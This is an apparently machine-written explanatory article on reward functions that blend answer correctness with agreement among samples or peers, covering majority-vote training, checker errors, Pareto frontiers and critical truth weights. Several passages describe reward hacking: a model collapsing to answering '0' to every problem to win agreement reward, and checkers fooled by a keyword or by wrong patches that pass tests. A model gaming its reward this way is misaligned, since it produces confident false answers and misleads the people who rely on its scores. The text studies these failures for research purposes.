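# Rewards that blend correctness with consensus, and how much weight truth needs

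## What a blended reward is and why designers use one

A blended reward scores an agent's answer on both its correctness and its agreement with the answers of others. The agent may be a language model in training, a simulated member of a social network, or a decision maker in an economic model. The truth weight is the share of the score that depends on correctness, and the rest depends on agreement. An agent does best by being right when the truth weight is high, and by giving the answer everybody else gives, right or wrong, when it is low.

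The number that sets the mix has no standard name, though "truth-anchoring weight" describes it well enough. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses similar language for labelled examples that "anchor the reward to ground truth", but there it means adding some questions with known answers to the training set, not setting a weight.

### The formula

The blended reward is a weighted sum:

R = w·T + (1 − w)·C

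Here T is the truth term, C is the agreement term, and w is the truth weight, which runs from 0 (agreement only) to 1 (correctness only).

Suppose a model answers the same arithmetic question eleven times. The right answer is 12, but six of its answers are 15, four are 12 and one is 9. Let T be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let C be 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other.

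| Answer | Samples | T | C | R at w = 0.8 | R at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 15 (wrong, popular) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 (wrong, rare) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At w = 0.8 the right answer wins easily. At w = 0.2 the popular mistake earns four times as much.

The ranking also depends on how C is defined. If C is instead the share of the *other* ten samples that give the same answer, 15 gets 0.5 and 12 gets 0.3. At w = 0.2, the right answer now scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 and the popular mistake scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the order flips even though the weight and the samples haven't changed. A truth weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what C measures and how much it varies between answers.

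Many papers leave the truth term alone and add agreement as a bonus, T + λC. Dividing R by w gives exactly this form, with λ = (1 − w)/w, and dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. A truth weight of 0.8 is a bonus coefficient of 0.25, and a truth weight of 0.2 is a coefficient of 4. Going the other way, w = 1/(1 + λ). (Agreement alone, w = 0, has no λ.)

Papers use different notation for the weight on truth, w. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026), which simulates opinion on social networks, uses α for this weight, as does *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, by the philosophers Mohseni and Williams (2019). *Social Value of Public Information*, by the economists Morris and Shin (2002), uses r for the weight on closeness to other people, so w is 1 − r. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays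 a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes a reward as f + λc and uses α for how much a training update counts an answer's effect on the scores of the other answers. Because "α = 0.2" can mean different things in different papers, it is best to check the formulas before comparing values.

### How a reward changes a language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer and receives a score, or reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a model this way by adding two equally weighted rewards, one for correct final answers and one for proper formatting. The model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. So adding several reward terms together was already ordinary practice before anyone included one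 for agreement.

The algorithm DeepSeek-AI used was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which is now a default choice. An earlier method, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO drops that model. It samples a group of answers to the same question, takes the group's average reward as the yardstick, and gives each answer an "advantage":

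advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a pure truth term makes the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. A blend makes it more like the answers with higher blended rewards. For the eleven answers in the table, the mean reward at w = 0.8 is 0.4, so the right answer is 0.4 above the mean and the popular mistake is 0.2 below it. At w = 0.2 the mean is about 0.51, the right answer is 0.31 below it, and the update pushes the model towards 15.

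### Where the truth term comes from

The simplest truth term compares a final answer with an answer key. For code, the trainer runs the program against tests. For mathematics written in a formal language such as Lean, software checks every step of the proof.

A forecast can't be checked when the model makes it, so the trainer has to wait for the outcome. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects questions each evening about events due the next day. An agent searches the web and states a probability for each. The following evening, the system looks up what happened, fills in the reward and updates the model, leaving out questions whose outcome it cannot yet find. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) scores such forecasts with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting its actual estimate.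 Its 32-billion-parameter model improved by 27% on one of these rules, the Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0).

All of these sources have limits. The obvious one is cost, because somebody has to write the answer key, and in medicine or finance that requires an expensive specialist.

Truth terms are also sparse. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that GRPO then has nothing to learn from that question (apart from the penalty some trainers apply for drifting from the original model). In forecasting, outcomes also arrive late and are noisy. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) observes that a lucky guess can turn out correct and a well-supported forecast wrong.

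Checkers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the software and models that check answers. Rule-based checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject about 7 to 14% of right ones, often because of notation. Program tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of the software tasks sampled, an attacker making repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. Even a Lean proof certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Language models acting as judges tend to err towards accepting answers, and in one study a judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones.

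Errors of this kind lower the effective weight on truth. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors shrink the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, where J is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. For the judge just mentioned, J is about 0.50. Suppose a designer sets w = 0.5, with that judge as the truth term and an error-free agreement term that runs from 0 to 1. The truth term then contributes a gap of 0.25 and the agreement term a gap of 0.5, the same ratio a perfect checker would give at w = 0.33. This arithmetic assumes that the model cannot learn to cause the errors. When it can, the damage is much greater. In one experiment in the survey, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the checker wrongly rewarded the word "python".

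### What the agreement term measures

The most common agreement term in language-model training is the majority-vote reward, shown in the table above. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 answers to a question, treats the most frequent one as correct, and gives 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. The method uses no human labels.

A finer measure of consensus includes the reasoning as well as the final answer. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, compare each chain of reasoning with every other chain in its group, once by meaning and once by word overlap, and average the results. Their α sets the balance between meaning and word overlap and has no bearing on truth. *ConsensusBench* (2026) measures the proportion of listed "consensus" steps that a solution covers and uses an α of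 0.5 to balance this against the final answer.

The peers can also come from other models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a small model trains only on those of its answers that match the consensus of three models from other families. This guards against one model's idiosyncrasies, but not against mistakes that all the families share.

In simulations of people, agreement usually means matching what one's neighbours say in public. Mohseni and Williams measure it as the fraction of an agent's neighbours who have made the same declaration. Unusually, their truth term is the agent's own estimate of the probability that the declaration is true, since nobody in the model ever learns the answer. Seier and colleagues let agents guess 0, guess 1 or abstain. A right guess adds 0.1 to the truth term, a wrong one subtracts 0.2, and abstaining adds nothing, so an agent rewarded only for truth should guess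 when it is more than two-thirds sure. The agreement term uses the same two numbers to score a guess against each neighbour's choice, then averages the scores. A neighbour who abstained counts as a mismatch.

Under these definitions, an answer's score depends on what other agents answer, and their scores depend on it in turn, so "the best answer" is not well defined on its own. The usual tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two agents both know the right answer, with T and C each worth 0 or 1. If both give the same wrong answer, each receives 1 − w. An agent that switches to the truth alone receives w. When w is below one half, neither has a reason to switch, so the shared mistake is an equilibrium. The shared truth is also an equilibrium and gives both a higher reward, but the reward doesn't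 guarantee that they reach it. Seier and colleagues test for equilibrium in much the same way, by letting a single agent deviate while the rest of the population keeps its choices.

### Why add agreement at all

Perfect truth terms that take no effort to obtain are rare. A designer who had one might well set w to 1 and leave agreement out. The most common reason for adding agreement is that it takes almost no extra work to measure where truth is unavailable. GRPO already generates the samples, and counting matches among them doesn't require an expert. Using agreement this way assumes that common answers tend to be right. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes training batches that keep checked answers wherever they exist and use signals such as agreement only for the remaining questions.

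Agreement can also separate answers that the truth term scores alike. A checker that sees only the final line gives the same score of 1 to a sound derivation and to a muddled one that happens to reach the right number. Son and colleagues found unsound reasoning in 35% of the least typical correct solutions and 22% of the most typical, so they give an agreement bonus among the answers that the checker has already accepted. The same property is more dangerous when every answer in a group is wrong, because the truth term then scores them all the same, and an agreement term that isn't restricted to correct answers determines the update alone.

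Sometimes, though, people want coordination for its own sake. A model that picks option A when A comes first and option B when B comes first is unreliable, even if it is often right. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) adds a consistency reward, with its own weight λ, for making the same choice when the options are reordered. In the model of Mohseni and Williams, citizens value harmony with their neighbours whether or not it leads them to the truth.

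Here agreement is a goal in itself, whereas in the earlier cases it was a proxy for correctness or sound reasoning, and this changes what counts as a loss. Suppose that lowering w from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces accuracy by two points and raises agreement by ten. The designer has gained nothing if agreement matters only as a proxy for truth, but has made a trade, possibly a good one, if agreement has value of its own. Such trades lie along a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither quantity can rise without the other falling. DeepSeek-AI accepted a similar trade with a different term. It added a reward for keeping the model's reasoning in one language, found that performance fell slightly, and kept the reward because people preferred the more readable text.

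It also matters whether agreement benefits the whole group or only the individuals who seek it. In Morris and Shin's model, each person chooses a number and is penalized for being far from the true state of the world, and also for being further from the crowd than other people are. Everyone therefore has a private motive to conform. But one person's gain from conforming is another's loss, so the second penalty sums to zero across the population, and Morris and Shin measure social welfare by distance from the truth alone.

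## When agreement is evidence of truth and when it is not

At w = 0, an agent earns its whole reward by agreeing with others. Training can make it more accurate only where the common answer is also the right one. How often that happens depends on how accurate each voter is and whether the voters make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers. The voters judge independently, and each is right with the same probability. Suppose there are three voters and each is right with probability 60%. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right 98% of the time.

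The same arithmetic makes a group less accurate than its members when each member is right less than half the time. If each of 101 voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 2% of the time. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 90% of the time on half the questions, 30% on the rest |
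|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 59% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 54% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

The last column shows the effect of shared errors. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but half the questions contain a trap that catches most voters. As the group grows, it gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the trap questions wrong, so its accuracy falls from the single voter's 60% towards 50%.

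A language model that answers the same question many times is an example of the case in the last column. Its samples are drawn independently, but they all come from the same parameters, so a systematic error in the model affects all of them. Drawing more samples identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, but doesn't make that answer true.

A majority answer is more likely to be right when a question has many possible answers, because the right one needs only to be more common than any single wrong one. ("Majority" in this literature usually means the largest group, even if it is less than half.) If a model is right on 40% of its attempts at an arithmetic problem and its errors scatter over dozens of different numbers, the majority answer is still right. Multiple-choice questions offer fewer wrong answers, so errors are more likely to coincide.

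### How well agreement predicts correctness in practice

Across 265,000 sampled answers, grouped into sets of 50 answers to the same question, the correlation between a set's level of agreement and the correctness of its majority answer was positive in every comparison but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from the AIME mathematics competition.

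Agreement was most informative for mid-tier models that still had room to improve, and least informative for the most consistent model, a frontier model. On GPQA, at least 80% of that model's answers agreed in 77% of the sets, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement sets, or roughly 37% of all sets. A designer who trusted only its high-agreement answers would have been right only slightly more than half the time.

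An exploratory check on three Claude models found the same overconfidence at the top tier. Models from different companies also shared confident errors more often than expected by chance, so a jury of different companies' models is less independent than it may appear.

### What training on the majority does

Unlike taking a single vote, training on the majority vote changes the model that produces the answers for the next vote. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 responses to a question give the same wrong answer, 10 are right, and 4 are wrong in other ways. Under the majority-vote reward, GRPO gives each of the 18 an advantage of about +0.88 and each of the other 14 about −1.13, so training discourages each correct response as strongly as each of the 4 other wrong ones.

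Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer and leaves the other answers in the same proportion to each other. If the rewarded answer is wrong and starts with a 56% share, its share rises to 72% after one round and 98% after five. Over those five rounds, the right answer's share falls from 31% to 1.7%, so more than half of new groups of 32 answers would not contain it. If the trainer then brought back the answer key, most groups would have no right answer to reward, which is why an early majority error tends to be permanent.

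Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state a proposition about model collapse in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. For a given question, the probability that the model gives its most probable answer converges to 1 as it trains on the majority-vote reward. If that answer is false, the model ends up receiving full reward for it, which they call reward hacking.

The proposition is slightly idealized. In a small group, the most frequent answer can differ from y* by chance, and many trainers add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which keeps the probability below 1. But the penalty has to be large to matter. In the objective Zhang and colleagues write down, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 still allows the odds of a consistently rewarded answer to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000.

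The proposition holds whether y* is true or false. When the model's most common answer is right, the same process turns a model that is right on 40% of its attempts into one that is right nearly every time. On this account, majority-vote training makes a single sample about as accurate as the majority vote already was, but no more accurate.

The share of correct rewards is a poor guide to whether training on majority votes is going well. Shen and colleagues audited a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, trained on questions from MATH-500, a standard test set. They compared each majority-vote reward with the one an answer key would have given, in successive windows of 15 updates. The rewards matched 94.67% of the time in the first window and 94.21% in the last, so more training did not make them more reliable. Wrong answers that were rewarded (false positives)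 outnumbered right answers that were not (false negatives) in every window. In the last window, false positives made up 82% of the errors, or a little under 5% of all rewards.

Majority voting can produce mostly correct rewards even when it picks a wrong answer, so a match rate of 94% is less reassuring than it sounds. If 5 of 32 answers share the same wrong value and the other 27 are wrong in 27 different ways, the vote picks a false label, but 27 of the 32 rewards are still correctly 0. The 5 incorrect rewards go to the answers that training reinforces. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, the same audit on a set of 40 competition problems found that 14,571 of 30,281 positive rewards, nearly half, went to wrong answers.

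The majority-vote reward has a second weakness, which appears only across questions. The reward does not depend on what the question is, so a model could earn full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2025. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which this happened. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using a vote among 16 samples for each question. The model's scores rose at first and collapsed after about 500 steps.

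By step 846 the model gave 0 as its final answer whatever the problem. In one of the two examples they print, it worked out correctly that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and then answered 0. In the other it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, and again answered 0. The model could evidently still do the science. But separate chains of reasoning sometimes reach different results, whereas a constant never disagrees with itself, so the constant is the safer way to earn an agreement reward. Once every sample says 0, every advantage is zero and GRPO cannot leave that state. (An agreement bonus gated on correctness would have paid nothing for these answers, but it needs a checker.)

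Of the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority vote and kept its gains. It had seen an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text before this training. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both failed, and the Llama model got worse at mathematics while its training reward went up.

A rising agreement rate does not by itself show that a model is improving. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked the share of samples that match the majority while Qwen2.5-7B trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Under majority vote, the share rose much faster than under true labels and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22% with voting and to 63% with true labels. This gap overstates the disadvantage of voting in general, because the model was tested on the same questions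 it trained on, and training on their true answers can let it partly memorize them.

### Why majority-vote training often works anyway

Majority-vote training does better when models are tested on questions separate from the training set. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and scored them on eight other benchmarks. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 44.9% before training, 50.2% after majority-vote training and 53.5% after training on true labels, so voting achieved about three-fifths of the gain from true labels without using any labels. The share was about four-fifths for Qwen3-4B-Base but only about an eighth for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

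When Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the accuracy of its majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The single-question account does not easily explain such gains, because majority answers should not improve if training only concentrates the model on the answers it already gives most often.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that it is a mistake to look at one question at a time. Each training step uses a batch of questions, 256 in their main run. For each question, the algorithm computes a gradient, the direction to move the parameters to raise the reward on that question. It then adds up the gradients and moves the parameters once. Because all questions share the same parameters, the model's answers to each question change mostly because of the other questions' gradients. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's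 own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answers to its own question, and it does harm only if the errors from many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

To make this exact, they split the majority-vote update into two parts. One part points along the update that true labels would have given, and any shortfall there only makes the step smaller. The other part is at right angles to it and sends the model in a different direction. Call the size of this second part, relative to the true-label update, M. Then

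M² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of them whose majority answer is wrong. s_e is the typical size of an error, and s_g is the typical size of a true-label gradient. ρ_e measures how far the errors point in a common direction, and ρ_g measures the same for the true-label gradients, with 0 meaning no common direction.

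When ρ_e is 0, the sum of the errors grows in proportion to the square root of the number of errors, while the true signal eventually grows in proportion to B. M therefore approaches zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. When ρ_e is above 0, M never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), no matter how large the batch is.

Suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority. If the errors share no direction, the update points about 26° away from the true gradient with 16 questions in the batch, 13° with 256 and 3° with 4,096. If the errors line up with each other as strongly as the true gradients do, the angle stays above about 17° however large the batch is.

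The argument depends on whether real voting errors share a direction, so they measured it. For five models from the Qwen and Llama families, they recorded the gradient of every response and computed the update that each kind of label would have produced from the same responses. Two true-label updates from different questions had a cosine between 0.37 and 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. A majority-vote update was about as close to a true-label update from different questions as another true-label update was. Once corrected for the noise from sampling questions, the cosine between the two kinds of update was 1 within the margin of error for every model. The voting errors had no more common direction than a purely random reward.

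In the first batch of the main run, 76 questions had a wrong majority. The majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the effect of the wrong label.

In the most telling experiment, Wilson and colleagues flipped a fixed number of the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and varied which ones they flipped. They chose them either at random or by a rule that picked the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. This rule amounts to a hidden preference for brevity. The table gives the corrected cosine between the update from the flipped rewards and the true-label update (sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1).

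| Which rewards flip | About 10% flipped | About 20% flipped | About 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Chosen by length | 0.77 | 0.29 | −0.13 |

With 20% of rewards wrong, the model trains in the right direction if the errors are unrelated, but mostly doesn't if they share a pattern. With 30% wrong, the length rule pushes the model away from the truth.

An experiment by Rahman and colleagues partly fits this. They replaced true labels with the model's own most common wrong answer to each question, which is what a mistaken vote would reward. Qwen models training on mathematics and science kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models got worse from about 50%, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in training data. Batch averaging alone does not explain this difference, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to what the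 models learned beforehand. The models that got worse tended to reach right answers through reasoning that did not support them, and they fitted false labels almost as fast as true ones.

These results are in tension with the collapses, and the length of training probably explains much of the difference. Wilson and colleagues analysed runs of 20 steps on one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, whereas Qwen2.5-3B collapsed after 500. Over the nine steps for which they tracked errors, the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than a random walk. They also expect trouble when a trainer reuses the same questions repeatedly, which is normal when a model adapts to a small test set. In some of the runs by Shen and colleagues, the model went through the same 30 questions 40 times. Answering 0 to everything is also about as coherent as an error can be, because the same change in behaviour is rewarded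 on every question at once.

On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples started at 74.7%. Within 20 steps, training with voting raised it to 77.2%, a small but real improvement, while training with true labels raised it to 84.5%. Doubling the batch did not close the gap in an earlier comparison. Single-sample accuracy differed much less, rising 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with true labels, so a designer who judges an agreement reward by that measure alone will miss most of the difference. In this run, voting mostly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first try, as the single-question account predicts.

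### Recovering a correct minority

Voting uses only the number of samples that give each answer. If the right answer is in the minority, some other feature of the samples might still identify it. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) uses two such features, how similar the chains of reasoning are and how confident the model was while writing them.

The method links every pair of samples that share a final answer, and no others. The link is stronger when the two texts overlap more and when the model gave higher probability to the words it wrote. Every sample starts with the same weight. The algorithm then repeatedly raises the weight of samples with strong links to other heavily weighted samples and lowers the rest, until the weight settles on one group of strongly linked samples. That group's answer replaces the majority answer as the training target. The more closely a sample fits the group,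 the higher its reward.

Because all samples start equal, a larger group starts with more total weight, and a minority has to make up for that through stronger links. Suppose n right answers compete with m wrong ones that all agree, where m is larger. Let c_right and c_wrong be the strength of the links inside each group. The right answer wins only if

c_right > [(m − 1)/(n − 1)] · c_wrong

With 8 right answers against 24 wrong ones, the right group's links must be 23/7, or about 3.3, times as strong as the wrong group's. Similar reasoning alone cannot produce that difference. Under Mehrish and Vascon's settings, and leaving confidence aside, a link between two agreeing samples has a strength between 0.55 and 1, so one group's links can be at most about 1.8 times as strong as the other's.

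Weighting samples by confidence lowers the threshold if the model is more confident when it is right. The threshold is multiplied by e^(−δ/τ), where δ is the gap in average log-probability per token and τ is a constant set to 0.25. The measured gap cuts the threshold to 0.29 of its former value, from 3.3 to roughly 0.95, so the 8 can beat the 24 even if their reasoning is slightly less alike. In the experiments, the linked-samples method without confidence weights did no better on average than a plain vote, which is consistent with this analysis.

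Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the full method raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points over the untrained models, against 20.4 for majority vote, a modest gain of 1.3 points. The largest single gain, 7.5 points, is less impressive than it looks because it took Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 21.2% to 28.7% on GPQA, where guessing scores 25%. The improvements on hard mathematics problems are more convincing, such as the rise from 50.7% to 56.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on the most difficult part of MATH-500. On AIME, however, Qwen3-8B scored 42.8% with the full method and 46.7% with majority vote.

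CoRE has no correct minority answer to recover when the samples are unanimous or when none of them is right. It also depends on the model being less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. If the model is more confident in its wrong answers, the factor has the opposite effect and reinforces the error. CoRE can do little for a highly consistent model that is often wrong, like the frontier model in the GPQA measurements, because its samples seldom include a sizeable minority that disagrees with the wrong answer.

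Shen and colleagues bring in evidence from outside the model. They train a second model, the rectifier, to judge whether a solution is correct, using a small labelled set of questions separate from those in the main training and giving extra weight to wrong majorities and right minorities. The main training itself uses no true labels. Instead, the rectifier checks the most common answer to each question. If it rejects that answer, it checks the runner-up, and if it rejects both, no answer to that question earns a reward. On 92,160 responses from one run, this removed 73% of the false positives and gave 98% as many correct rewards as voting did.

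Qwen3-1.7B averaged 55.4% on 40 competition problems over three runs with voting, 60.0% with the rectifier and 64.7% with true labels, so the rectifier closed about half the gap between voting and true labels. The rectifier was trained on only 20 labelled questions, with 10 more for calibration, but it had 4 billion parameters, against 1.7 billion for the model it corrected. In a single run with a rectifier the same size as the trained model, the gain over voting was 1 point.

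## The frontier between accuracy and agreement, and the points a weight can reach

Lowering the truth weight can make an agent less accurate in two ways. In a real trade-off, the agent loses accuracy but gains agreement. In a training trap, it loses accuracy without increasing agreement, because training has failed to reach another outcome that is at least as good on both measures. A designer can settle a real trade-off only by deciding how much to value agreement relative to accuracy. A better starting model or a different training schedule can remove a trap without changing the final truth weight.

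### Pareto dominance

On a graph with accuracy on the horizontal axis and agreement on the vertical axis, each point is an outcome, meaning the average truth term and average agreement term that some way of answering earns. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on both axes and higher on at least one. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) use this definition in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. For example, an outcome with 80% accuracy and 60% agreement dominates one with 70% accuracy and 60% agreement. If the second outcome had 75% agreement instead, neither would dominate the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of available outcomes that no other available outcome dominates.

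If both weights are positive, the outcome with the highest blended reward is always on the frontier. If it were not, some other outcome would be at least as high on both terms and higher on one, so its blended reward would be higher.

The argument fails at both ends of the scale. At w = 1, agreement has no effect on the reward, so two equally accurate outcomes tie even if one has much more agreement. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one action scores 0.8 and 0.2 on two rewards, and another scores 0.8 and 0.7. The actions tie if only the first score counts, although the second action dominates. Any positive weight on the second score breaks the tie, so a truth weight just below 1 can add agreement where doing so doesn't reduce accuracy.

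### Frontier points that no weight selects

An outcome can be on the frontier without being the best at any weight. Suppose an answer key gives half marks for a partly right answer, and agreement is a similarity score between 0 and 1.

| Answer | T | C | R at w = 0.3 | R at w = 0.444 | R at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unpopular | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.556 | 0.68 |
| Half right | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.535 | 0.528 | 0.52 |
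| Wrong, popular | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.556 | 0.40 |

None of the three answers dominates another, but no weight makes the half-right answer the best. It beats the right answer only when w is below 0.412, and it beats the wrong answer only when w is above 0.474. As w rises from 0, the wrong answer is best until w = 4/9 (about 0.444), where the right answer becomes best and accuracy jumps from 0 to 1.

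The graph shows why. Outcomes with the same blended reward lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w), and maximizing the reward means sliding that line as far outwards as it can go while still touching an available outcome. The line can stop only at a corner or along a flat edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. Halfway between the right answer and the wrong one, the edge of the hull is at an agreement of 0.6. The half-right answer has an agreement of only 0.55, so it lies inside the hull and no truth weight selects it. If it had 0.65, it would lie outside the line between the other two and would win at every truth weight between 0.412 and 0.474.

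Engineers already knew about this limit when Das and Dennis (1997) explained it geometrically in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. They also explained a second problem, which occurs even when the frontier has no dents. The weight sets the slope at which the line touches the frontier, so evenly spaced weights generally do not give evenly spaced outcomes. If the frontier is a quarter circle, with accuracy and agreement each running from 0 to 1, raising w from 0 to 0.25 increases accuracy by 0.32, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds only 0.05.

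A designer may well want an outcome that no weight selects. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner choosing among three sites. Two yield one mineral each, and the third yields some of both but less in total. The owner might prefer the third site because it keeps two groups of clients happy, even if a weighted sum would never choose it. They also point out that people find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to state weights in advance, which is a reason to map the frontier before choosing.

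### What randomizing changes

An agent that can randomize can reach more outcomes. If it gives the right answer half the time and the popular wrong answer the other half, its average accuracy is 0.5 and its average agreement is 0.6. This mix dominates the half-right answer, which is then no longer on the frontier. Roijers and colleagues discuss a similar case with three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None dominates another, but an even mix of the first two averages (1.5, 1.5) and dominates the third.

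The agent can get the same averages without tossing a coin. Given a hundred questions like the one in the table, it could answer fifty truthfully and give the popular answer to the other fifty. This matters where randomizing would be objectionable, as in Roijers and colleagues' example of choosing a patient's treatment. But someone who asks a single question gets either the truth or a popular falsehood, never the half-right answer, and the averages don't show this difference.

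A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here are answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcomes of randomized policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents, so every point on its frontier is best at some positive weight. When there are two objectives, a mixture of two non-random policies is always enough to reach a given point, according to a theorem in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Statisticians have a much older version of the same result, which Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) explain in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*. Under mild conditions, once a statistician can randomize between decision rules, every undominated rule minimizes the average loss for some set of weights on the possible states of the world.

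But a point that is best at some weight may tie with many others. At w = 4/9, every mixture of the right answer and the popular wrong one earns the same reward, 0.556. At a slightly higher weight only the right answer is best, and at a slightly lower weight only the wrong one is. Randomizing between the two answers produces the points in the middle of the frontier, but no weight makes any one of those points the only best choice.

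Qiu and colleagues recommend a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarization, for this reason. It measures how far an outcome falls short of the best attainable value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and selects the outcome whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.4 for the right answer, 0.5 for the wrong one and 0.25 for the half-right one, so the formula selects the half-right answer. If the agent can randomize, equal weights select a mixture that gives the right answer about 56% of the time, and other weights select other mixtures.

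The drawback is that this formula has to apply to averages. Suppose an agent earns (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next, against a target of (3, 3). Its total meets the target, but each step on its own misses it badly. A trainer therefore cannot score the steps separately and add up the results, as standard algorithms do. Weighted sums do not have this problem, which helps explain why they are so common. Many recent methods that look different rely on a weighted sum, according to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

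A language model randomizes whenever it samples an answer, so in theory its frontier has no dents. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) warns that fixed weights miss parts of the frontier in language-model training, and proposes changing them as training proceeds. Both claims can be true, because the proofs cover every possible randomized policy, while a training run reaches only the policies that its network can represent and its optimizer can find. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) notes that weighted sums and similar formulas often approximate the frontier poorly in practice. A designer who has trained one accurate model and one agreeable model can still fill a dent between them by choosing at random which one answers each question.

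### The critical weight against fixed peers

Suppose now that the peers are fixed. Their answers might come from other models, from people or from a stored set of samples, and they do not change in response to the agent. On a given question, let Δ be the amount by which the popular false answer leads in agreement, and let g be the amount by which the true answer leads in expected truth score. Choosing the true answer gains w·g and costs (1 − w)·Δ, so it earns more when

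w > Δ / (g + Δ)

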